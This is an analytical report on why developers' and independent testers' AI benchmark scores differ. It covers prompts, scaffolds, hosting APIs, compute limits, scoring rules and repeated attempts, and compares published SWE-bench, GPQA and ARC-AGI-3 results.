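- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result;
- a comparison with human performance, or a reason for leaving it out;
- the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

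An example from McCaslin and colleagues shows why such details matter. For its report on the model o3, OpenAI changed the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, into open-ended ones. That made the test harder and more realistic. Unless OpenAI had explained the change, an outsider who ran the published version and compared the scores would not know that they came from different tests.

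STREAM is voluntary, but outsiders can grade a developer's report against it without the developer's consent. A good grade would show only that the report is informative, since STREAM does not assess the quality of the test. Others might still be unable to repeat the results, because the model version, the scaffold or the questions may be private.

Every Eval Ever takes a more practical approach, with a format that has fields for the tester's relationship to the developer, the harness, the prompt, the temperature, the token limit and the reasoning setting. Programs can fill in many of these from a harness's output, so testers have less to enter by hand. But the format cannot recover what a tester never saved or released, and the database accepts records with blank settings, such as Writer's. *Evaluation Cards* is deliberately just as permissive. It shows readers the gaps but gives no grades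 and sets no pass mark.

The European Union comes closest to an obligation. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible, as the network notes. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is law. But a developer could make a test reproducible for a regulator without giving the public anything to rerun.

### What testers have reason to withhold

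Publishing everything about a test would sometimes do harm. The Canadian AI Safety Institute addresses this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department, ISED. The institute says that evaluators should by default disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest, but it makes three exceptions.

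Some tests can't be published in full without spreading dangerous information. A test of knowledge about weapons may need detailed questions and correct answers, which would teach readers what the test is meant to detect. Methods for getting around a model's safeguards are risky for a similar reason, since attackers could follow a full account. For both, ISED suggests sharing the details only with vetted recipients, such as government institutes or the developer. The public would get a general description, perhaps with invented examples.

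The remaining exception is that the institute proposes withholding some of the harmless questions too, to limit contamination. Because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training, the institute thinks that only withholding a large share would reduce contamination substantially, but it does not specify how large. It suggests that impartial bodies, including government institutes like itself, should keep the withheld questions.

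McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers would have a second opinion, but they would have to trust it because they still could not run the test.

All of these arguments concern questions, answers and methods of attack. They give almost no reason to withhold a temperature, a token limit or the number of attempts, because publishing these settings would neither help anyone build a weapon nor contaminate a later model. A developer could keep every question in a weapons test secret and still publish the basic settings of the run. Developers may have commercial reasons for keeping a prompt or a scaffold private, but the Canadian institute does not list such reasons among its exceptions.

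## Why do two teams testing the same model get different scores?

Two teams testing the same model can differ at every step of the test. The tester's prompt passes through the scaffold (if there is one) and the API to the company that hosts the model. The reply then goes to the scoring program or, in an agent test, to a machine where the model carries out its work. An unpublished setting matters only if it changes the score. Some settings change it by a point or two, and others by more than thirty.

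### Prompt and temperature

Epoch AI compared four published implementations of GPQA Diamond, and no two were the same. The research group EleutherAI sets the temperature to 0 by default. OpenAI's *simple-evals* sets it to 0.5 and tells the model to think step by step. The chip company Groq also uses 0.5 and nearly the same wording, but omits that instruction. OpenAI's code for gpt-oss uses 1.0. The four also differ in the system message, the standing instructions that come before the question. *simple-evals* gives two Claude models a long one and reasoning models none.

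The choice of prompt and temperature seems to matter little for recent models on a simple test. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures and got scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could explain. The prompt could still have a small effect, since a real difference of two or three points would be hard to detect with 198 questions.

Prompts can affect scores more in agent tests. In a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that it ran the model on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, with an extra paragraph of advice. The paragraph, similar to one in Codex, told Astra to avoid needless test files and follow the project's conventions. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version of the benchmark, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.6%. The footnote applies only to Astra, so some of the gap may come from the advice. OpenAI adds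 that it did not optimise the wording for the test.

### The scaffold

Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds alone changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Each scaffold has its own prompt, settings and tools, so switching changes several things at once.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro in two scaffolds: Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line, and OpenAI's Codex. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the full-size model scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex. The mini version scored 38.3% in Terminus-2 and 50.7% in Codex, and the nano version, the smallest, scored 37.4% and 52.1%. A buyer who saw only the Terminus-2 scores would think the full-size model led the nano version by 13 points, but in Codex its lead was under three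 points.

The largest scaffold effect on record comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the "Provider Adapter", keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long, which developers call compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

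| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort shifts the score by as much as 45 points in the standard scaffold but by about three in the Provider Adapter. The effect of reasoning effort on this test depends on the scaffold, so simply adding up the effects of separate settings can give the wrong total.

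*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had explained the mechanism about five weeks earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly, and OpenAI could see in the logs that it dwelt on every move and made little progress. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages, so Sol could no longer see its early moves. With the two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

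### The interface and the hosting company

Even with the same scaffold, testers can get different scores because they reach the model through different APIs. Most hosting companies accept requests in the format of OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, which lets one program test many models but can lower their scores. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that its newer Responses API improved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own API implementation and the standard format on tau-bench, where the model deals with a customer played by a second model. Epoch AI does not explain MiniMax's figure, but loss of the model's reasoning is a plausible cause. OpenAI says it has traced surprisingly low scores on ARC-AGI-3 and at least one earlier public benchmark to software that dropped the model's reasoning.

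For an open-weight model, the tester usually also has to pick a hosting company. Epoch AI put GPQA Diamond to five open-weight models through a range of hosts, four times each, and kept everything else the same. Scores differed between hosts for every model, though by varying amounts. The causes were mundane:

- Some hosts turned requests away because too many had arrived. Epoch AI tried each question up to three times and then counted it as wrong.
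- Some returned empty replies, or replies that stopped before the token limit.
- Some had a lower token limit than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, and Epoch AI dropped hosts that could not supply them.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning setting that Epoch AI had sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. gpt-oss therefore did equally well at low, medium and high effort.

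Suppose a model would score 80%, but its host rejects one request in ten. If the tester counts the rejected requests as wrong answers, the score is 72%. If the tester leaves them out, it stays at about 80%. Epoch AI counted them as wrong in this experiment because it wanted to measure the hosts. It normally removes such errors before publishing a model's score.

Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was then a newer model, than with established ones. It is therefore a bad idea to rely on an unfamiliar host during launch week, when readers most want an outside score. The developer's own API is the natural reference, but Epoch AI notes that it often has weaker data security guarantees, which is a problem for testers who keep their questions secret. OpenRouter paid for the requests sent through its service, and Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.

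### The machine the agent works on

In a programming test, the agent runs its code on a computer that the tester provides. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in Anthropic's computing cluster.

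The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed that amount but also used it as a limit, and killed any task that exceeded it for even a moment. The company that provides the leaderboard's machines was more lenient about brief excesses.

Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource limits, ranging from the recommended amount, strictly enforced, to no limit at all. Under the strict limit, 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure. At three times the recommended amount, only 2.1% did, but the model's score barely changed (p = 0.40, well within chance) because most of the tasks that no longer crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, infrastructure failures fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher than under the strict limit (p < 0.01).

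Between three times the recommended amount and no limit, failures fell by 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't account for all of the gain. The agent was also solving tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. One task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing the usual data-science packages, and on a small machine they run out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory, so which approach succeeds depends on the machine.

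Extra memory raises scores less when the tasks need fewer computing resources. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that five times the memory added only 1.54 points. It also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the API slows down when it is busy, but it did not measure this. A developer can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its tests, which outsiders can't easily do.

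Anthropic advises distrusting gaps of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the setups are known to match. The 3-point threshold is a rule of thumb drawn from one benchmark, and Anthropic tested mainly its own models. CAIS is among the testers who publish the setup details readers need to apply this advice: 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 100 minutes per task.

### Scoring

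Changing the scoring rule can halve a model's score even if the model does exactly the same thing. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports two scores for the model of the same name: 66.9% with credit for partly finished tasks and 32.0% when only complete success counts. The ranking can change too, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beats Muse Spark 1.3 with partial credit (68.3% to 66.9%) but loses to it without (31.4% to 32.0%).

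Two teams might get different scores from identical answers if they use different models to grade them. Some benchmarks use a second model to grade answers, as in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, or to play the customer, as in tau-bench. Epoch AI says the choice of this second model can have a sizeable effect, but gives no figure. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade both its models and those of its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI describes this as the benchmark's intended procedure.

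### Luck and repeated attempts

Even two teams that run a test in exactly the same way will get slightly different scores, because the model's replies are partly random. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 publication on statistics for AI tests, points out that the usual standard error overstates the uncertainty in a score on a fixed set of questions. A checker who uses that error to compare two runs of the same questions may therefore mistake the effect of different settings for chance.

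How much the replies vary depends on the type of question. NIST looked at two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. On problems about the validity of arguments, they more often got the same question right on one try and wrong on another, so a rerun of that task would probably differ more from the original.

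Allowing several attempts at each task raises a model's score, and the size of the increase depends on how difficulty varies across tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and has a 20% chance on each of the others scores 60% with one attempt. If one success in four attempts is enough, it solves 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the harder half, and its score rises to about 80%. A model with a 60% chance on every task would also score 60% with one attempt, but would reach 97% with four.

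OpenAI reports both first-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%, so most of its failures must have been on tasks it almost never solves.

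Picking the best of several settings is a milder form of the same thing. OpenAI's announcement gives each model's highest score "at any effort", so its ARC-AGI-3 score for Astra is the 99.9% from high effort rather than the 98.6% from maximum effort.

### One scaffold for everybody, or each developer's own?

Testers who want to compare models usually run them all in the same scaffold. This stops a developer from scoring higher through better software around the model. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for this, and warns that a tester who customises the setup for each model may end up tuning it to the test.

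The same scaffold can affect models differently. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning as they work, so a scaffold that discards that reasoning hurts their performance more than it would hurt a model not trained to keep it. The CAIS results suggest how large this effect can be. In Terminus-2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5%, but in the scores the two developers reported themselves, GPT-5.4 won by 57.7% to 53.4%.

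The alternative is to run each model in the best scaffold its developer has. This shows what the model can do, and it is closer to what customers get when they buy a product such as Codex. But the score then depends on how well the developer built the scaffold as well as on the model, and it is harder to reproduce, as Epoch AI points out. OpenAI recommends tests that use the settings of its own products. That is fair, since its customers use those settings, but it also raises OpenAI's scores.

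ARC Prize now publishes both results because it thinks they measure different things. The standard scaffold shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Publishing both seems the best policy available, as long as nobody compares one model's standard-scaffold score with another's adapter score.

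OpenAI's table lists Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, with a footnote saying that Astra's settings were different. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, in which Astra got 62.7%, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison. In July, OpenAI had measured Sol at 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings as Astra, which would have been a better comparison, at least for those games. The table also lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says the model reached 99.95% in its scaffold.

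### The coding scores of September 2026

Four developers released models in the first days of September 2026 and reported their scores on DeepSWE v1.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Meta's model appeared to be the best at agentic coding, with Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, argued that the developers had tested under different conditions and disclosed only some of them, so the scores could not be treated as results from one experiment.

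DeepSWE is better placed than most benchmarks to settle a dispute over scores. It has 113 programming tasks, which the company Datacurve had written from scratch. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard runs every model four times on each task, always in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Timeouts count as failures, but runs that fail because of a fault at the hosting company are excluded.

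According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Meta says it also used mini-SWE-agent, at maximum reasoning effort. It ran its own model and copied its rivals' scores from the leaderboard. On 4 September the leaderboard did not yet include Muse Spark 1.3, and Meta gave no margin of error. Meta's table lists Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%, while OpenAI's lists them at 73.7% and 72.7%. Meta seems to have copied whole numbers and added a zero after the decimal point. If so, the rounding favours both rivals by 0.3 points, and the decimal places in their scores add no precision.

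Muse Spark's lead over Astra is 1.3 points, or about one and a half tasks out of 113. Even if each developer ran every task four times, as the leaderboard does, random variation in the replies could give each score a standard error of up to 2 points. The scores therefore can't reliably establish the order of the top three.

Fable 5.1's deficit is too large to dismiss in the same way. It scored 6.7 points below Astra and also trailed two older Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5. It may be weaker on these tasks, or its safeguards may have lowered its score. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and TechSpot reports that it scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, five points more than Fable 5.1. It is not known whether the safeguards also lowered Fable 5.1's score on DeepSWE. On Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which covers other tasks, Fable 5.1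 came first with 70, ahead of Astra with 67, according to TNW.

Other rows of the launch tables are much harder to reconcile. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol appear in both OpenAI's and Meta's tables, so they can serve as a check on the two companies' methods:

| Benchmark | Model | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Opus 5 | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 73.0% |
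| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Opus 5 | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| AutomationBench | Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 46.7% |

AutomationBench tests office workflows from start to finish. Astra probably does better on it than Muse Spark, even though Muse Spark scored 49.6% in Meta's table and Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's. Opus 5 appears in both tables, and it narrowly beats Muse Spark in Meta's but trails Astra by 14.5 points in OpenAI's. Marie suspects that the two companies' tests differed in the benchmark's version, the scaffold, the tools, the budget or the scoring.

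The OSWorld 2.0 scores differ partly because OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work without the internet, and used the official settings for Claude instead of the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's own report. Anthropic reported 75.4% for Opus 5, so the same model had three scores in one week. Scores can also change with the benchmark version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Meta's table and 37.3% on version 4.0 in OpenAI's.

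The companies were open about borrowing scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards. Marie accepts this if the source is named and the method is the same, but objects that a new model may get the newest scaffold and a search for good settings, while its rivals are represented by older results, some of them obtained at lower reasoning effort. A developer can also favour its rivals. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first model in the series, promises them the better of their own reported score and Meta's rerun.

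Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had changed figures around the time of the launch. By TNW's account, archived copies of the announcement showed changes to five metrics. Fable 5.1's score on the mathematics test FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some edits favoured Anthropic's models. OpenAI's page has also listed Fable 5's score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 as both 42.0% and 44.5% at different times.

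OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run. If so, a table that ranks models by tenths of a point implies far more precision than the scores have. Anka Reuel, who led the work on *Evaluation Cards*, and Mike Hardy, both of Stanford, were more critical and used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought the score changes were ordinary, because the model, scaffold and grading are often still changing hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should have to say what changed when they revise a published score.

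## When outsiders rerun the tests, do developers' numbers hold up?

Outsiders who rerun a simple question-and-answer test usually get within a point or two of the developer's score, but on agent tests their results are usually several points lower.

Vals AI's score for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was close to OpenAI's own on one benchmark but further below it on another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* lists GPT-5.1 at 88.1% on GPQA Diamond and 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Vals AI's score on GPQA Diamond was 86.6%, only 1.5 points lower. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the model at 69.8%, 6.5 points lower than OpenAI's figure.

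Outsiders' results can also be wrong. Inspect Evals listed a score of 65.2% for GPT-5.1 on GPQA Diamond, but Vals AI's score was very close to OpenAI's, so the Inspect Evals figure probably reflects a fault or a weak setting in that run.

### Seven models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight models, one from each of eight developers. It took each developer's best model among those it had tested itself. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used another tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven published scores are the developers' own:

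| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

Epoch AI compared each model's published score with its own result and found no difference larger than chance would explain. It concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

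The test was too weak to rule out a small bias. It checked each model separately, and Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a developer's score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high to fail. If every developer had added three points to an accurate score, all seven would probably have passed.

Averaging the differences is a better way to detect a bias that developers share. The seven developers' scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, or about two questions out of 198. If Epoch AI's standard errors are right for this purpose, the average has a standard error of about 1.0 and a 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.1. The data would then be consistent with no inflation, and also with inflation of three points.

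But those standard errors are probably too large here, because they mostly reflect luck in the choice of questions, and both sides used the same 198. The spread of the seven differences is a more direct guide. Their standard deviation is 1.0, so the standard error of their average is 1.0/√7, or about 0.4. The 95% interval, which is wider than usual because there are only seven values, runs from 0.2 to 2.1. On this calculation, developers' scores were probably slightly higher.

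Even a real one-point difference would not show that developers inflate their scores. It could come from the prompt, or from Epoch AI's rule that an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong, which can only lower a score. With one model from each of seven developers, there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

The one-model rule also left out at least one large disagreement. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's sixteen runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points, so that model would have failed the check that Opus 4.1 passed. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings. This is plausible for a model of that age, since prompts used to matter more than they do for current reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

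### A bigger sample and a bigger gap

A larger comparison was less favourable to developers. In SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme, collected 194 cases in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). Donahue, who was mainly studying the gap between American and Chinese AI, found no significant difference between the two countries' developers in how far their scores exceeded outsiders'.

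The comparison started with 7,699 scores from three collections. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, LLM Stats gathers developers' claims, and Epoch AI's database has both kinds of score. A language model matched the different names for the same model or benchmark. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, each pair of scores was then checked for whether the model variant, benchmark version and testing method were the same. Pairs that matched on all three were graded gold. Those with uncertainty about one were graded silver, and those with a known difference in method were graded bronze. Pairs with different models or benchmarks were discarded.

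Most of the 7,699 scores were never compared, because either developers or outsiders, but not both, had tested the model on that benchmark. Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, counts only 15 of more than 400 benchmarks as having enough scores from both groups.

One sentence in SPAR's description of the method could mislead readers about the result. It gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% in Artificial Analysis's test, and calls this 0.2-point difference typical of the average. But the example is a single pair of scores, and its difference is far below the average of 5.0 points that Donahue reports as the main finding.

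A minority of badly matched pairs, or a minority of developers with very generous methods, could produce most of the average 5.0-point gap. If the 194 pairs are independent, the width of Donahue's interval implies that the individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and Donahue describes their distribution as skewed towards large positive gaps. If developers and outsiders agreed exactly in four pairs out of five, and the developer's score was 25 points higher in the fifth, the average gap would be 5 points and the standard deviation 10, close to the real figures.

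Some of the compared scores may well come from tests run with different methods. A program compared the testers' settings where they were on record, and a language model judged whether the methods matched where they were missing. A mismatch in reasoning effort alone could create a gap between scores. In OpenAI's results, o3 scored 4.8 points more on GPQA at high effort than at low. SPAR's audit of the project found 27 problems with the method. The most severe included a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of variants and arbitrary limits for outliers.

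Donahue's result covers many more models and tests than Epoch AI's. It is still evidence that published scores tend to be higher than outsiders' scores, but it is weak evidence about why.

SPAR also acknowledges that the method cannot detect training on benchmark questions, which would raise the developer's and the outsider's scores alike.

### How often do two reports disagree?

Reuel and colleagues looked for disagreements in the database behind *Evaluation Cards*, and their results can sound reassuring or alarming depending on the denominator. The database has 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, but 98.2% of them have scores from only one party, so nothing can be compared. In 7.2% of the remaining 900 or so pairs, or about 65, the parties' scores differ by more than 5%. The scores also differ by more than 5% in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 "multi-organization metric groups".

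The rates probably differ because two parties can report different kinds of results on the same benchmark. For example, one may give the overall accuracy and the other the accuracy on algebra questions. Such a pair has two reporters but no comparable scores, so it cannot count as a disagreement. A metric group contains scores for the same model on the same part of the benchmark by the same measure. The 7.2% therefore understates how often comparable scores disagree. The 51.9% is more relevant, though it is based on only 181 groups.

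Neither percentage is strong evidence about developers' own numbers. Only 180 pairs in the whole database have both a developer's score and a third party's, so most of the disagreements could be between two third parties. The count also includes disagreements regardless of which score was higher.

For most of the scores in the 98.2%, the single reporter is an outsider, such as a leaderboard that tests many models, rather than the model's developer. Developers are the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

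The 5% threshold is also a poor test of whether two scores really conflict, because it ignores chance, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. How often two identical runs would differ by more than 5 points depends mainly on the number of questions. Take Miller's example, in which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and suppose that two teams each run the test once with the same settings:

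| Questions in the test | Chance of a gap above 5 points |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 64% |
| 198 | about 24% |
| 500 | about 5% |
| 5,000 | practically none |

Two careful teams would usually appear to disagree by chance on a 30-question mathematics test, and about a quarter of the time on GPQA Diamond. The true rates may be lower because real models often answer more consistently than the one in the example, and averaging several runs lowers them further. On very large tests, the threshold misses some real differences, such as a three-point gap on 5,000 questions, which is far larger than chance would explain.

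A better rule would compare each gap with its own standard error. Calculating that error requires the number of questions and attempts behind each score. Without those numbers, we can't tell how much of the 51.9% reflects real conflicts and how much is noise.

### The gaps on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best agent test for checking developers' numbers, because most leading developers reported scores on it and several outsiders ran it on many models. In February 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt its version of the benchmark and retested important models. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, a blog post based on Epoch AI's announcement, gives the new scores as 68% for GPT-5.1 and 74% for GPT-5.2, compared with the 76.3% and 80.0% OpenAI had reported.

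The blog is a second-hand source, but Vals AI's results support it:

| Model | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 68% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 74% | 75.8% |

The two outsiders' scores are within two points of each other on each model and 4 to 8 points below OpenAI's. Chance could explain the smallest of the four gaps, but probably not all of them. All three sets of scores put GPT-5.2 ahead of GPT-5.1, by 6 points in the outsiders' tests but only 3.7 in OpenAI's. OpenAI's scores exceeded the outsiders' by more on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-5.2, which made the new model look like a smaller advance.

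Omitted tasks and tight token limits can be ruled out as explanations for Epoch AI's lower scores. Epoch AI left out 16 of the 500 tasks because they did not run reliably on its machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. That could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and leaving out the same tasks changes GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by 0.1 points. Epoch AI's token limits were so high that a model reached them only when something had gone wrong, such as when it got stuck in a loop.

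Other differences in test setup might also affect scores. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution, but a developer's setup may leave either available to the model. OpenAI used the maximum reasoning effort, while Vals AI uses each provider's default configuration except for the token limit. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the scaffold.

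Epoch AI's earlier results show why an outsider's score shouldn't be treated as the true one. When Epoch AI improved its scaffold, environments and token limits in February, scores rose significantly. Anyone who had compared its older scores with the developers' would have blamed the developers for a gap partly caused by Epoch AI's setup.

The next table makes the same comparison for more models. Most of the developers' scores in it are second-hand, taken from There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* and a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev. Vals AI ran all nine models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that gives the model only a command line.

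| Model | Developer's score | Vals AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4% | 68.8% | +11.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 69.8% | +6.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 74.2% | +6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% | +5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | +4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 75.8% | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 77.4% | +2.2 |
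| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% | +1.8 |

The developer's score is higher every time, by 5.0 points on average. The usual gap is probably smaller, because most of these models come from near the top of lists of developers' scores, where flattering results are more likely.

The gaps matter for anyone choosing a model. Seven of the nine developers' scores lie between 79.6% and 80.9%, which looks like a tie, but Vals AI's scores for the same seven models range from 68.8% to 78.8%. Epoch AI has found that a good scaffold helps weak models more than strong ones, which may partly explain why scores from each developer's preferred setup are closer together.

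Vals AI may be partly responsible for the largest gap. In the same scaffold, two older Qwen models, 3.6 Plus and 3.6 Max Preview, scored 73.4% and 72.8%, and even the small Qwen 3.6 27B scored 70.0%. Qwen 3.7 Max scored lower than all three, and a poor fit with the scaffold or a problem at the hosting company seems a more likely explanation than a worse model.

An older case had an even wider gap. The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general* reports that OpenAI claimed 48.9% for its model o1, while the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got 30%. OpenAI had used Agentless, a scaffold that leads the model through a fixed procedure, and Cuadron used OpenHands, which lets the model decide how to proceed. Cuadron suspected that the fixed procedure favours models that have memorised solutions, but the comparison cannot show that. It does show that o1 did much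 worse when it had to plan its own work, which is useful to know about a model that OpenAI promoted for its reasoning. Cuadron's test was not a replication, because it changed the scaffold, which was the main thing OpenAI's result depended on.

SWE-bench Verified can no longer provide much new evidence on whether developers' numbers hold up. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% in Vals AI's simple scaffold, so a developer could report at most three points more. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

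### Do scaffolds explain the gaps?

Changing the scaffold has moved scores on this benchmark by more than nearly all the gaps in the table, so scaffold differences could explain those gaps. Some direct evidence also suggests that the setup matters more than who runs the test. The SWE-bench team runs its own leaderboard using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The blogger Simon Willison welcomed this leaderboard because the labs had not reported the scores themselves. Vals AI used the same scaffold, and its scores were within a point of the SWE-bench team's for both models. Claude Opus 4.5 got 76.8% from the SWE-bench team and 76.4% from Vals AI, while Anthropic reported 80.9%. GPT-5 Mini got 59.9% from the SWE-bench team and 60.8% from Vals AI. However, SWE-bench is an agent test, and other kinds of test may differ.

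Vals AI's results don't support the simplest version of the explanation, that developers use better scaffolds than outsiders do. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the simple scaffold but 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own product. Claude Opus 4.8's score also fell, from 88.6% to 85.8%, in Anthropic's Claude Code. Both models spent much less time on each task in these products. GPT-5.5 took under two minutes in Codex and about seven in the simple scaffold. The products may be set up to finish quickly and cheaply, whereas a developer that wants a high score can let the model work for longer. Reasoning effort and time limits may therefore explain as much of the gap as the tools do.

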